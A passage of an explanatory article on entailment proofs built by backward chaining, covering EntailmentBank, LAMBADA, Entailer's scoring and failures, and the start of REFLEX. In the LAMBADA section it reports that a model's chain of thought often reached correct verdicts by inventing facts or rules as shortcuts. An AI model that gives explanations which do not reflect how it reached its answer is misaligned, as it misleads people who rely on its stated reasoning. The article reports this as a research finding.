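# Entailment proofs built by backward chaining: showing how a language model's answer follows from its beliefs

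## Textual entailment, proof trees and backward chaining

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and this training lets it answer questions. An entailment proof justifies one such answer with a tree of plain sentences. The answer is at the top, and the statements below it should together imply it. Since 2022 researchers have built several systems that have a model produce the tree as well as the answer. These systems start at the answer and work back toward statements that the model accepts as true.

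A model asked whether a magnet can pick up a paperclip will answer yes. It would also answer yes to thousands of other questions, including some about steel and iron, but its first answer doesn't show which of those other statements support it, or whether any do. Models can write fluent explanations, but Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) point out in *Entailer* that these can fail in two ways. The answer may not follow from the explanation, or the model may answer no when asked whether one of the explanation's own sentences is true. A chain of thought, the free-form reasoning that a model writes before its answer, can fail in both ways.

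### What a person would typically infer

The standard used here for whether an answer follows from an explanation is looser than logical entailment. It comes from the task of recognising textual entailment, which Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set out in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). On their definition, one text entails another if people would typically infer the meaning of the second from the meaning of the first. They told their annotators to accept inferences that are very probable but not certain. For example, a news sentence about a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal counts as entailing that the cardinal died in 1993, even though he could, in theory, have died of his wounds the following year. NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) still gave as the standard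 definition that a human reading the text "would infer that H is most likely true", where H is the hypothesis.

Textual entailment differs from logical deduction, which is valid only if the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) shows that each relation can hold without the other. "There are Algerians in Paris" textually entails "There are Algerians in France" because readers know that Paris is in France. The first sentence does not logically imply the second, since Paris could become part of another country. Conversely, a contradiction logically implies every sentence, including "El Paso is the capital of Texas", but readers would not infer that from a contradiction.

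The axioms of arithmetic logically imply a theorem a hundred steps away, but they don't textually entail it, because an ordinary reader of the axioms would not infer it. Yet each step may be obvious on its own. Textual entailment is therefore not transitive, since A can entail B and B can entail C without A entailing C. This is a good reason to write out the intermediate steps.

Korman and colleagues would also define entailment by what a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring, even if the reader would not think of it, and drop the words "most likely". With those words, "John entered a million-ticket raffle" would entail "John lost". They also make the relation relative to a group of readers, since a chemist can draw inferences about ferrous sulfate that most people cannot. People who build systems have mostly not adopted these refinements. Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024),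 in *From Models to Microtheories*, take entailment to mean that some statements "reasonably imply" another, and they acknowledge that it has no fully formal definition. Programs that detect entailment learn from labelled examples instead, so in practice a valid step is one that resembles the steps annotators marked as valid.

### A tree about a paperclip

Here is a small entailment tree, with each sentence's premises indented beneath it.

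- A magnet can pick up a paperclip.
  - A magnet pulls on things that contain iron.
  - A paperclip contains iron.
    - A paperclip is a piece of steel wire.
    - Steel contains iron.

The root, at the top of the tree, is the hypothesis, which is a candidate answer written as a declarative sentence. A sentence's premises are the sentences offered as grounds for it. An entailment step consists of a set of premises and the one sentence they should imply. This tree has two steps, one ending in "A paperclip contains iron" and the other in the hypothesis. Leaves are sentences with nothing beneath them. "A paperclip contains iron" is an intermediate conclusion because it follows from the sentences about steel and is also a premise for the root.

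Most readers would accept both steps, but neither the steps nor the tree as a whole is a deduction. If "car" replaces "paperclip" in the upper step, the premises still hold, since a car contains iron and a magnet pulls on things that contain iron, but the conclusion no longer follows. The original step relies on the reader's unstated assumption that a paperclip weighs almost nothing. New information, such as that someone has glued the paperclip to the desk, can also break an entailment while leaving every premise true, which cannot happen to a valid deduction. Tafjord and colleagues call such trees "proofs" for convenience and note that they lack the guarantees of formal ones. Uncertainty also accumulates across steps. If each step held 95% of the time and failures were independent, a three-step tree would hold about 86% of the time and a ten-step tree about 60%.

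Backward chaining is a way of finding such a tree when only the root is known. On the paperclip it goes like this:

1. Take the hypothesis as the goal and look for sentences that would establish it. "A magnet pulls on things that contain iron" and "A paperclip contains iron" would do.
2. Check each of them against whatever counts as already settled. Suppose the sentence about magnets is settled. It becomes a leaf. The sentence about the paperclip is not settled, so it becomes a goal of its own.
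3. Look for premises for the new goal. "A paperclip is a piece of steel wire" and "Steel contains iron" would establish it, and suppose that both are settled.
4. No open goals remain, and the search stops. Had the steel-wire sentence failed its check, the search would have gone back and tried other premises.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes a single step of backward chaining in general form. Given a goal *s*, the prover proposes statements *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ such that it is easy to prove that they together imply *s*. This shifts the difficulty from *s* to the *t*'s, and the search succeeds if they are easier to settle than *s* was.

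Forward chaining starts from the accepted facts, derives what follows from them, adds the results to those facts and repeats until it derives the hypothesis. Its weakness is that it also derives many irrelevant conclusions. When the hypothesis is about a paperclip, facts about steel and iron also lead to conclusions about bridges, rust and frying pans.

### EntailmentBank

Training a model to build trees requires examples, and no collection of multistep trees existed before 2021. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues presented the first, EntailmentBank, in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021). They drew 1,840 questions at random from ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and three trained student annotators wrote a tree for the correct answer to each. A typical question is why astronauts need oxygen in their spacesuit backpacks. The annotators could take leaves from a pool of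 relevant sentences from WorldTree, a corpus of elementary science and general knowledge, or write in facts that the pool lacked.

Annotators were instructed to write steps that "a person would typically infer", each making a single inference, and to spell out everything a young child would need to know. A second annotator reviewed the steps. A tree took about twenty minutes, and the whole collection took about 600 hours of paid work. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps. Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the largest have seventeen.

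EntailmentBank's annotators usually worked upward from the leaves, so the trees record how people would justify an answer they already know is right, not how a person or model reached it. The collection also contains no bad trees, so a model trained only on EntailmentBank gets no examples of steps it should reject.

In the first experiments, Dalvi and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model. It reproduced the annotators' tree perfectly 35.3% of the time when given exactly the right leaves, but only 2.9% of the time when it had to find the leaves in the whole corpus. When people judged 50 of the trees built from the right leaves, they accepted 58%. The same sentences often fit together in more than one acceptable way, and automatic comparison with a single reference tree marks the alternatives as wrong, which still matters for interpreting later scores.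 Dalvi and colleagues also cut the trees into single steps and trained a model to produce one step at a time, so that a user could pick a premise and ask for the reasons behind it. This process is backward chaining when it runs without the user.

### Who supplies the facts

Systems differ in what they count as "already settled" in step 2 above. Many receive their facts from outside. *METGEN* (2022), for instance, takes a hypothesis and a set of supplied sentences, discards those that look irrelevant, and searches for a tree from both ends at once. Working from both ends can save time. If each step offers *b* choices and the shortest proof has *D* steps, a brute-force search in one direction takes time on the order of *b*^*D*, while two searches that meet in the middle take 2*b*^(*D*/2). With ten choices and four steps, that is 200 rather than 10,000.

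*LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest example of backward chaining over supplied facts. The system takes a goal and a "theory", which is a list of facts and if-then rules in ordinary English, and returns a verdict of proved, disproved or unknown. For example, the goal might be "Eric is blue", and the theory might contain the facts "Eric is rough" and "Eric is cold" and the rule "Rough, cold people are blue". A conventional program runs the search and calls on a language model for four small tasks.

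The program first has the model look for a fact that proves or disproves the goal (*Fact Check*), but here there is none. The model then picks out rules whose conclusion matches the goal (*Rule Selection*) and turns the conditions of a matching rule into sub-goals (*Goal Decomposition*), here "Eric is rough" and "Eric is cold". The program repeats the procedure on each sub-goal, down to a fixed depth, and tries shorter rules first because they tend to have fewer conditions to prove. Both sub-goals turn out to be facts. Finally, the model compares the sign of the rule's conclusion with that of the goal (*Sign Agreement*). Both are positive ("Eric is blue"), so the goal is proved. If the goal had been "Eric is not blue", the same search would have disproved it. If no rule proves or disproves the goal within the depth limit, the program returns "unknown".

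Kazemi and colleagues tested LAMBADA with PaLM 540B, a large Google model from 2022, and compared it with the same model writing a chain of thought. On the hardest puzzles in ProofWriter, a synthetic test with proofs of up to five steps, LAMBADA's accuracy was 44% higher in relative terms when "unknown" was among the possible verdicts. They also read the chain of thought for 50 five-step puzzles where it had led to the right verdict, and found the reasoning correct in 28% of them. Much of the rest relied on facts or rules that the model had made up, often as a shortcut to the verdict. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct. Fifty puzzles is a small sample and PaLM is long out of date, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models, but the researchers did directly observe right answers with explanations that did not support them.

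They also tried simply having the model write its chain of thought backward, from goal to premises. The verdicts were about as accurate as with the usual order, but the proofs were considerably worse. The order of the sentences therefore doesn't explain the benefit, which seems to come from the outside program that tracks the open goals and asks the model only small questions. More recently, *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) describes a system that reasons backward over supplied premises, some in logical notation and some in plain language, and verifies each step as it goes.

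A LAMBADA proof shows only what follows from the facts in the input, so it cannot reveal the model's own view of the world. Those facts must be coherent with one another but need not be true ("Nice people are red" is one of them). Kazemi and colleagues assume that the input contains every rule, and leave drawing knowledge from the model itself to future work.

The rest of the systems here address the other problem, where the premises have to come from the model. Dalvi and colleagues had already made a small attempt at it by training a version of their model that was given only a question and its answer and had to generate every sentence of the tree. On questions from several domains, about 35% of the sampled trees were valid and substantive. But without a list of premises to consult, a search needs another way to decide that a premise can be accepted without further proof. Tafjord and colleagues'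 system, Entailer, does this by asking the model whether the premise is true.

### Belief, and three properties of a proof

Tafjord and colleagues use a deliberately minimal definition of belief, in which a model believes X if it answers "yes" to the question "Is X true?". For example, a model that answers yes when asked whether goldfish forget everything after three seconds believes that they do. "Belief" is a better word than "knowledge" here because the statement may be false. Tafjord and colleagues mention that a more demanding definition could also require the model to answer yes to paraphrases of X and to its implications. Their definition leaves open the disputed question of whether a yes reveals anything lasting inside the model. They call a proof *truthful* if the model believes all of its statements, even if many of those statements are false.

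Three further properties are easy to run together, partly because the word "faithful" gets used for all of them.

The answer *follows from the proof* when every entailment step is valid, so anyone who accepts the leaves has good reason to accept the root. Whether it follows depends only on the sentences, not on who wrote them or why.

A proof is *faithful to the system* when it correctly shows how the whole program, language model plus search procedure, selected its answer. If a program builds a tree for every candidate answer, scores the trees, and returns the answer with the best one, the winning tree explains why the program chose that answer, even if one of the tree's steps is poor. A program that picks its answer first and builds a tree afterwards may produce a flawless tree that played no part in the choice. Tafjord and colleagues use "faithful" in their summary to mean that the answer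 follows from the reasoning, and in their evaluation to mean that the selected answer is always the one with the highest-scoring proof.

A proof is *faithful to the model* when it correctly describes the computation that produced the language model's answer. When a model answers "yes" to the question of whether a magnet can pick up a paperclip, its computation may have involved steel and iron, or it may equally have relied on how often magnets and paperclips appear together in the training text. The proof tree about the paperclip would be the same in either case, so its sentences can't be used to tell which computation occurred.

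## Entailer: proving an answer from statements the model accepts

Entailer answers a multiple-choice question by trying to prove each option and returning the one with the best proof. Tafjord and colleagues built it at the Allen Institute for AI and published it in December 2022. As in LAMBADA, an ordinary program runs the search and calls a language model for small tasks, but in Entailer the model also supplies the premises.

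### Three functions of one network

The language model is the 11-billion-parameter T5. Tafjord and colleagues fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a narrower set of examples, to do three tasks. A short code at the end of the input selects the task.

- Given a hypothesis, it writes premises. For "A paperclip is made of metal" it wrote "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal".
- Given a statement, it returns a *direct score* between 0 and 1 for whether the statement is true. "A paperclip is made of steel" scored 0.995.
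- Given some premises and a conclusion, it returns an *entailment score* between 0 and 1 for whether the premises, if true, imply the conclusion. The step from the two steel sentences to "A paperclip is made of metal" scored 0.998.

For both kinds of score, the model outputs the word "true" or "false", and the score comes from the probability it assigns to those words. A statement counts as a belief if its direct score is above 0.5, whether that score is 0.51 or 0.99.

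Before the search for a proof begins, a separate T5 model merges the question with each answer option to form a statement, so "Is the sky (A) blue (B) yellow" becomes "The sky is blue" and "The sky is yellow". If the question has no options, an earlier question-answering system called Macaw supplies candidate answers. The program then handles each of these hypotheses separately, and compares them only after it has scored the proof of each.

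What a premise's score shows depends on whether the model can see the question. If the model accepts "Metals conduct electricity" on its own, that is evidence of a general belief, but if it also sees the question and a candidate answer, it may accept the sentence only because it fits the answer. Tafjord and colleagues trained the model on inputs with and without the question and answer, and on some with a context of related sentences. In their description of the test-time search, every scoring call takes only the statement, or only the premises and conclusion. This suggests that the scorer does not see the question, but the context is the only input they expressly rule out. The follow-up system TeachMe, described in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022), uses the same model and does give it the question and answer when it *writes* premises.

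### Learning to reject a bad proof

EntailmentBank provided the first part of the training data. Tafjord and colleagues split the trees for its 1,313 training questions into 4,175 single steps with about 9,000 true premises. A model can learn to write premises from these steps, but it can't learn to score steps because EntailmentBank contains no bad ones.

A model trained only on good proofs will write a proof of any claim, even a false one. For the claim that a rabbit has six legs, it will give the premises "A rabbit is an animal" and "Animals have six legs".

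Tafjord and colleagues used this habit to collect bad examples. They took an early version of Entailer, trained only on good proofs, and ran it on the three wrong options of every training question, which gave them 3,939 proofs of false statements. They set aside the few with more than two premises and paid crowdworkers to mark the other 3,673. The workers decided whether each premise was generally true and whether the conclusion would follow if all the premises were true. Three workers marked each proof, and three more marked it if the first three reached no majority. This produced 7,013 labelled premises and 3,391 labelled steps.

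Asking the two questions separately distinguishes false premises from invalid steps. The rabbit proof has a false premise but a valid step, because if animals had six legs, a rabbit would have six. A proof that dogs can fly because they are animals and some animals can fly has true premises but an invalid step. A model needs examples of both errors, or it may learn to mark a step as invalid whenever the conclusion is false.

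The crowd labels may not have fully prevented this. The instructions told workers that every conclusion was a wrong answer and that their job was to find where the computer had gone wrong. They also told workers to suspend disbelief about the premises, but people who are hunting for a mistake may find one in a valid step. The steps with true conclusions came from EntailmentBank, where every step counts as valid. A scorer could therefore do fairly well on the training data by using only the conclusion. Tafjord and colleagues don't break the labels down by verdict, so it's hard to say how much this shortcut would have helped. The standard for a valid step is also vague. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) attribute noise in datasets of this kind to the lack of a clear protocol for valid steps, and their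 system TREEWISE applies a stricter one.

After this training Tafjord and colleagues froze the model. They tested it on new sets of questions without training it on any of them.

### The search

To prove a hypothesis, the program does the following.

1. It gets the hypothesis's direct score.
2. It has the model write *k* candidate sets of premises. The model picks its words partly at random, so the candidates differ.
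3. It has the model score every premise and every step. If any one of these scores is below 0.5, the whole candidate goes.
4. It multiplies the scores within each surviving candidate and keeps the candidate with the highest product.
5. It treats each premise of that candidate as a new hypothesis and returns to the first instruction, down to a fixed depth.
6. If the proof it finds for a premise scores higher than the premise's direct score, it keeps the proof. If not, it throws the proof away and the premise becomes a leaf.

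For a hypothesis *H* with premises *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the proof score is

*s*ᵣ(*H*) = *s*ₑ × *s*(*p*₁) × … × *s*(*p*ₙ)

Here *s*ₑ is the entailment score of the step, and *s*(*p*) is the direct score or the proof score of a premise, whichever is higher. No score exceeds 1, so a proof can never score higher than the entailment score of its step. To save time, the program does not expand the premises if the entailment score is no higher than the direct score that the proof must exceed.

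The search stops when more reasons would not raise the model's confidence. In the main experiments, *k* was 6 for the root and 1 for everything below it, and trees could be up to three steps deep.

This search can miss the best tree. It chooses one of the six candidates at the root by the direct scores of their premises, before trying to prove any of those premises, and never goes back to the other five. A premise with a direct score of 0.45 eliminates its whole candidate, even if the model could have proved that premise from statements it scores highly.

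The root is treated differently. Entailer must return at least one step of reasoning for every option, so it keeps the best proof of the root even if that proof scores lower than the root's direct score. Every sentence below the root has passed the 0.5 filter, but the root has not, so the model may reject it when asked directly. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, reused Entailer's model and found an example. The model accepted that heating ice will cause it to melt, that melting ice will result in a puddle, and that these two statements together imply that heating ice will leave a puddle, but it rejected the conclusion.

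If a truthful proof is one in which the model believes every statement, this kind of proof falls short only at the root. It could still be the most useful kind, since it shows a consequence of the model's beliefs that did not come out when the model was asked directly. It could also mean that one of the premises is wrong. Entailer cannot distinguish these cases, and Kassner and colleagues built REFLEX to deal with such conflicts.

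### A suit of armor

Tafjord and colleagues report that Entailer could not confidently judge whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but assigned high confidence to two premises that imply that it does. In the version below, the rival answer and all the numbers are made up.

Suppose a model is asked which conducts electricity, a suit of armor or a glass lantern. Asked directly, it gives the armor a score of 0.60 and the lantern 0.70, perhaps because "lantern" and "electricity" often occur close together in text. Based on these scores alone, it would pick the lantern.

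For the armor, the best of the six candidates is this one, with a step that scores 0.95:

- A suit of armor conducts electricity. (direct score 0.60)
  - A suit of armor is made of metal. (0.98)
  - Metals conduct electricity. (0.97)

The proof score is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.90.

The program now tries to prove the premises. For "A suit of armor is made of metal", the model writes "A suit of armor is made of steel" (0.97) and "Steel is a metal" (0.99), with a step that scores 0.99. The product of these three scores is about 0.95, lower than the premise's existing score of 0.98, so the program discards the steel sentences and the premise becomes a leaf. The model's one attempt to prove "Metals conduct electricity" has an entailment score of 0.96, so it can't exceed the premise's direct score of 0.97, and this premise becomes a leaf too. The root stays at 0.90. If the steel proof had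 scored 0.99, the program would have kept it, and the root would have risen to about 0.91.

One candidate for the lantern is "A glass lantern is made of glass" (0.99) and "Glass conducts electricity" (0.03). The step is fine, but Entailer rejects the candidate because the second premise scores far below 0.5. It keeps another candidate, "A lantern uses electricity" (0.85) and "A glass lantern is a lantern" (0.99), whose step scores 0.60. The proof score is about 0.50, and suppose that no deeper proof improves it. The armor's score is higher, at 0.90, so Entailer returns the armor as the answer, with the two sentences about metal as the reason.

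The model replaced a doubtful conclusion with premises in which it had more confidence. Tafjord and colleagues say that Entailer does particularly well on questions like this. It helps less with plain facts. The model is already confident that Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System, so splitting this into "The largest planet has the greatest mass" and "Jupiter has the greatest mass in the solar system" doesn't help.

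### Accuracy

The tests used 500 questions from OBQA, a set of science questions with four options each, and 557 from QuaRTz, a set of questions about qualitative relationships. They compared answers chosen by proof with the same model's direct answers, where it picks the option it rates most likely to be true.

| | OBQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Best proof (*k* = 6 at the root, depth up to 3) | 75.2% | 75.4% |

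The gap on QuaRTz is about seven questions, which Tafjord and colleagues treat as no difference. They claim that the proofs come without a significant loss of accuracy, not that reasoning makes the model more accurate.

The two methods had equal totals on OBQA but didn't always give the same answers. On 51 questions, the direct scores led to the right answer and the proofs led to a wrong one. If that count comes from the run in the table, there must be another 51 questions where only the proofs led to the right answer, because the totals are equal. Choosing by proof would then have changed the outcome on about a fifth of the questions, half of the time for the worse.

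Deeper trees made no significant difference to accuracy, although the program used them often. On OBQA, 338 of the 500 proofs had more than one level, and on QuaRTz 434 of 557 did. Sampling six candidates at the root always did slightly better than taking the first one.

TeachMe tested the same model again. Before any user corrections, its proofs scored 72.6% on OBQA and 73.6% on QuaRTz, both slightly below the direct scores. With no corrections in its memory, TeachMe generates only one proof per option, which may explain the difference. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues instead attribute it mainly to scoring errors, especially invalid steps that the model accepts as valid. So "no loss of accuracy" depends somewhat on the settings, though the loss without sampling is small.

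In 2022, 75% was a good score for a model of this size with no training on the test sets. Tafjord and colleagues cite 65.4% for the much larger GPT-3, which was given a few example questions, and 91.0% for Google's PaLM 540B, which was given worked examples and pooled many attempts at each question. Entailer was behind the best systems when it appeared, and its accuracy is now only of historical interest.

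Tafjord and colleagues also tried combining the two methods by choosing the answer with the highest confidence from either a proof or a direct score. This brought no significant gain, and for 16.8% of the OBQA questions and 14.2% of the QuaRTz questions, the system returned a different answer from the one with the highest-scoring proof. In the ordinary mode, the highest-scoring proof is always faithful to the system, though not necessarily to the model. In the combined mode, a user has to check which method produced the answer before treating the proof as the reason for it.

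The search is slow. On a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory, a question with four options took about 80 seconds when proofs could have only one step, and about 360 seconds when they could be three steps deep. The extra depth did not measurably improve accuracy. It did produce longer explanations, but the human evaluation did not cover those.

### What readers thought of the proofs

For that evaluation, Tafjord and colleagues compared Entailer with Macaw, a system two of them had built in 2021 that writes free-form explanations for its answers. Six colleagues from their institute read 100 pairs of explanations of correct answers to OBQA questions, with one explanation in each pair from each system. The order was scrambled, and the readers didn't know that the explanations came from two systems.

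Human evaluators judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's version 57% of the time and Macaw's 23%. They judged about 90% of Entailer's premises correct and only one wrong. They were unsure about the rest, which tended to be vague.

The question of what could be used as an electrical conductor shows how Entailer's explanations typically differ from Macaw's. For the answer "a penny", Macaw explained only that metal conducts electricity, so the reader had to supply the fact that a penny is metal. Entailer gave "A penny is made of copper" and "Copper is an electrical conductor".

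Not all of the proofs were this good. Entailer supported the claim that plants are the source of tomatoes with "Plants are the source of food" and "Tomatoes are a kind of food", and the model accepted this step when it checked it. The reasoning is flawed because steak is also a kind of food, so the same argument would make plants the source of steak.

The comparison covered only single-step proofs, so it did not test the multistep trees for which the system was designed. It also covered only right answers. True premises are easier to find for a true conclusion, so the 90% figure can't be assumed to hold for wrong answers. The gap between 70% and 34% has several possible causes, because Entailer and Macaw differed in training data, in the intended form of explanation, and in whether the model checked its own sentences.

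Comparing Entailer with its own generator, minus the checks, would have isolated the effect of self-querying. Tafjord and colleagues left this comparison out because they thought the result was a foregone conclusion: the checks remove false premises and bad steps, so explanations without them must be worse. They add that a look at a sample confirmed this, but give no figures. Their argument is weaker than it sounds because the checks remove what the model rates as false or invalid, which may not be what a reader would reject. The comparison would have measured how well the two match.

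### Fifty-one failures

Tafjord and colleagues sorted the 51 OBQA questions that the direct scores got right and the proofs got wrong.

- **False beliefs (33%).** Entailer concluded that plants in a desert grow closer together, because a desert contains little water and a shortage of water makes plants crowd together to save it. The reasoning is fine and the second premise is false.
- **Faulty questions (20%).** Some questions had more than one defensible answer, for instance because it was unclear whether "animal" included humans.
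- **Near-tautologies (20%).** One premise more or less repeats the conclusion. The habit also appears in proofs of correct answers, such as one that supports "An example of data collection is speaking with a witness" with "An example of data collection is interviewing a witness".
- **Plainly invalid steps (10%).** New leaves begin to grow in the fall, according to one proof, because old leaves begin to fall then and new leaves begin to grow.
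- **Reasoning from a sufficient means to a necessary one (9%).** Cooking requires building a fire, because cooking requires heat and fire can heat things. So can an electric stove.
- **Ignored exceptions (8%).** Seeds are often found inside a strawberry, because seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a kind of fruit. A strawberry has them on the outside.

The last four kinds are failures of reasoning, and together they make up 47% of the cases. In each of these cases, the model gave the faulty step an entailment score of at least 0.5, since the program discards steps that score lower. There are only 51 cases, so the smaller percentages represent four or five questions each. The sample also excludes every question that both methods got wrong. False beliefs may be more common among those questions, because a false belief can mislead the direct score as well.

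The strawberry proof points to a gap in Entailer's search, which looks only for reasons in favour of each option. A person checking the proof would try to think of a fruit with its seeds elsewhere. Entailer doesn't search for counterexamples, and once a proof's premises and inference have passed, even a strong objection can't lower its score.

### The network that checks its own premises

Entailer uses the same network to generate the sentences in a proof and then to check them. Whether this is a weakness depends on what the check is for.

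If the aim is to find out what this model believes, the model itself must judge the statements. Whether a different model accepts that metals conduct electricity is irrelevant. The desert proof succeeds in this sense because it lets a user see a false belief and, in TeachMe, correct it.

The check is a much weaker guarantee that the premises are true. The same training text that led the model to write that plants crowd together to save water could also lead it to rate that sentence as true. The model uses the same weights to generate statements and to rate them, so its errors in the two tasks are likely to coincide. The model can also accept two statements that contradict each other, and Entailer does nothing about this.

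Letting the model check the steps is harder to defend. Tafjord and colleagues want to show that the answer *follows* from the model's beliefs, but whether one sentence follows from others doesn't depend on what the model thinks. If the model accepts an invalid step, the answer doesn't follow, even if the model believes the premises. Reasoning errors were the largest group of failures, and Dalvi Mishra and colleagues list invalid steps as the top cause. They recommend training the scorers further. Another option would be to have a separate judge check only the steps, which would leave the premises as the model's own.

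Two facts suggest that the check is useful even though the same network generates and scores the sentences. The scorers were trained on crowdworkers' labels, which came from outside the model and gave them information that the early generator lacked. The generator also ran at settings that make its choice of words unusually random, so it must have produced many sentences that the model would not accept and the check could filter out.

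### Multiplying the scores

The proof score is the product of the premises' scores and the step's score. It can't be read as the probability that all the premises are true and the step holds, because the scores are not probabilities and the premises are not independent of each other.

Premises in a proof are about the same subject, so they tend to be true or false together, whereas multiplying their scores assumes they are independent. This assumption does little harm when the scores are high. In the armor proof, with its fictional scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, the probability that all three premises hold must lie between 0.90 and 0.95 whatever the dependence between them, and the product, 0.90, is at the low end of that range. With three scores of 0.70, the range runs from 0.10 to 0.70, so the product of 0.34 is close to a guess.

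The other condition is the more serious problem. Entailer multiplies the model's raw scores, but Kassner and colleagues found that these cluster near 0 and 1, and had to rescale them before weighing one against another. Their formula turns a statement's score of 0.95 into 0.64 and a step's score of 0.95 into 0.17. They tuned the formula to make REFLEX work, so the new numbers aren't true probabilities either. Still, the large reduction for steps suggests that a raw step score of 0.95 should carry little weight.

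A product also falls with every extra factor. If every score is 0.97, a proof with one step and two premises has three factors and scores 0.91. If each of those premises has its own two-premise proof, there are seven factors and the score is 0.81. Some penalty for length is right, because a longer argument has more places to fail. Within a tree, extra length never lowers the score, since the program expands a premise only when this raises it. But when the program compares different answers, one that takes three premises to establish is at a disadvantage against one that needs two, even if both arguments are equally good.

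The formula doesn't reward a proof for being informative, which helps to explain the near-tautologies. Suppose that a false hypothesis has a direct score of 0.70, and the model restates it in slightly different words that also score 0.70. With a trivial second premise and a step that each score 0.99, the proof scores 0.69. A more informative proof with three scores of 0.88 gets 0.68, so it loses to the near-tautology, which mostly repeats the direct score. Proofs like this could account for part of the close match between proof-based and direct accuracy. Tafjord and colleagues don't report how common near-tautologies were across all the proofs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

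### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Entailer with a model from 2025 or 2026. The original is still available in two sizes, both built on T5, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *entailer-11b* model card. Kassner and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they expected their approach to carry over to models such as ChatGPT, but this was "still to be evaluated".

Repeating the Entailer experiment would no longer require fine-tuning. In 2022, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues had already sketched a way to do it by giving GPT-3 a statement, asking it to explain the statement with a two-step chain of reasoning, and then asking whether it accepts each premise and the inference step. OBQA would be a poor test because PaLM had reached 91.0% on it in 2022. A better test would use questions hard enough for a current model to get wrong, and measure how often the model still accepts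 an invalid step in its own reasoning.

Several systems from 2025 use parts of the method. *InteGround* includes a prompt for generating a set of premises that can prove a hypothesis, which helps plan what to look up. This is Entailer's first function without the special training, but *InteGround* uses it to find evidence outside the model. *LogicTree* searches for proofs with several prompted modules, one of which works backward when the search gets stuck, but the facts and rules come with the problem, as in LAMBADA.

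*VeriCoT* (2025) is closer in spirit. It goes through a chain of thought and, when a step neither follows from what came before nor contradicts it, asks a model for premises that would support the step. These can come from the problem's text or from common sense. It translates each premise into a logical formula and keeps those consistent with everything established so far. This test can catch a contradiction that a model would miss when judging sentences one at a time, but not a false premise that is consistent with the rest, such as the claim that animals have six legs in an argument that mentions no other animals.

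## REFLEX: finding and repairing contradictions among the beliefs

In the melting-ice example, the model accepted both premises and the step but rejected the conclusion. To resolve the contradiction, it has to reject a premise, reject the step, or accept the conclusion, but logic doesn't determine which.

REFLEX chooses which verdicts to change based on how confident the model is in each. Kassner and colleagues built it as a layer on top of Entailer's model. It collects statements that bear on a question, links them in a *belief graph*, and searches for the set of changes that resolves the conflicts with the lowest total penalty. Changing a confident verdict carries a higher penalty than changing a doubtful one.

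### Three earlier systems

Three earlier systems had already paired a language model with a *weighted MaxSAT solver*, the kind of program REFLEX uses to settle conflicts between statements. The solver labels each statement true or false so that the total weight of the violated constraints is as small as possible. The three systems differ in where they get the rules that connect the statements.

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) supplied the constraints themselves, giving the solver 2,612 about animals and plants, such as that a dog has a tail and that nothing is both a bird and a fish. They drew these from existing databases of general knowledge and filtered many of them by hand. They then asked Macaw, the system that Tafjord and colleagues later compared with Entailer, thousands of yes-or-no questions and let the solver revise the answers. For example, Macaw accepted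 both "A pine is a plant" and "A pine is a vertebrate". Rejecting the first would have clashed with further beliefs, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected the second. Consistency rose from 72.5% to 96.0%, and F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false acceptances and missed truths, rose from 69.3% to 85.8%. Most of Macaw's errors were false acceptances ("A poodle is a bathroom"), which rules about what can't be true together catch well. But the test favours the method, because the researchers used the same constraints to infer many of the answers they counted as correct.

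Someone has to collect such constraints by hand for every new subject. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, avoided this with ConCoRD. It gets its constraints from an entailment classifier, a separate program that labels one sentence as entailing another, contradicting it, or neither. In the paper's example, a model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The classifier labels the two answers as contradictory, and the solver switches the Afghan one to the model's second choice, Kabul. On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the smaller of two Macaw models from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. With the hand-gathered constraints instead, consistency was a little higher (0.934), but F1 was only 0.862. ConCoRD's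 constraints depend on the classifier's labels, which may not match what the question-answering model believes about what follows from what. They also link only two sentences at a time, so they can't represent a step that needs two premises.

In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write the reasons itself. For a claim such as "War cannot have a tie", they asked it for a reason why the claim is true and a reason why it is false, and then did the same for each reason. A branch ended at a sentence that GPT-3 judged consistently, accepting it and rejecting its negation, or the reverse. A solver then chose the most consistent set of verdicts. On CREAK, a set of true-or-false claims, this method was right 85.2% of the time, against 64.8% for a chain of thought from the same model. However, the system never asks GPT-3 whether a reason implies the claim, so GPT-3 might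 well reject some of the implications that settled its answer. The system instead estimates each link from how likely GPT-3 is to write that reason for each answer, or it uses an entailment classifier. The classifier's links worked better, with 72.5% accuracy on another test against 65.6% for the estimated ones.

### Building the belief graph

REFLEX asks the model about the rules as well as the statements. Kassner and colleagues introduce the method with the question of which animal gives live birth, a giraffe or a spider. When asked about each animal separately, the model answers yes for both and is more confident about the spider.

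Like Entailer, REFLEX turns each option into a hypothesis and works backward from it. For each statement it does the following.

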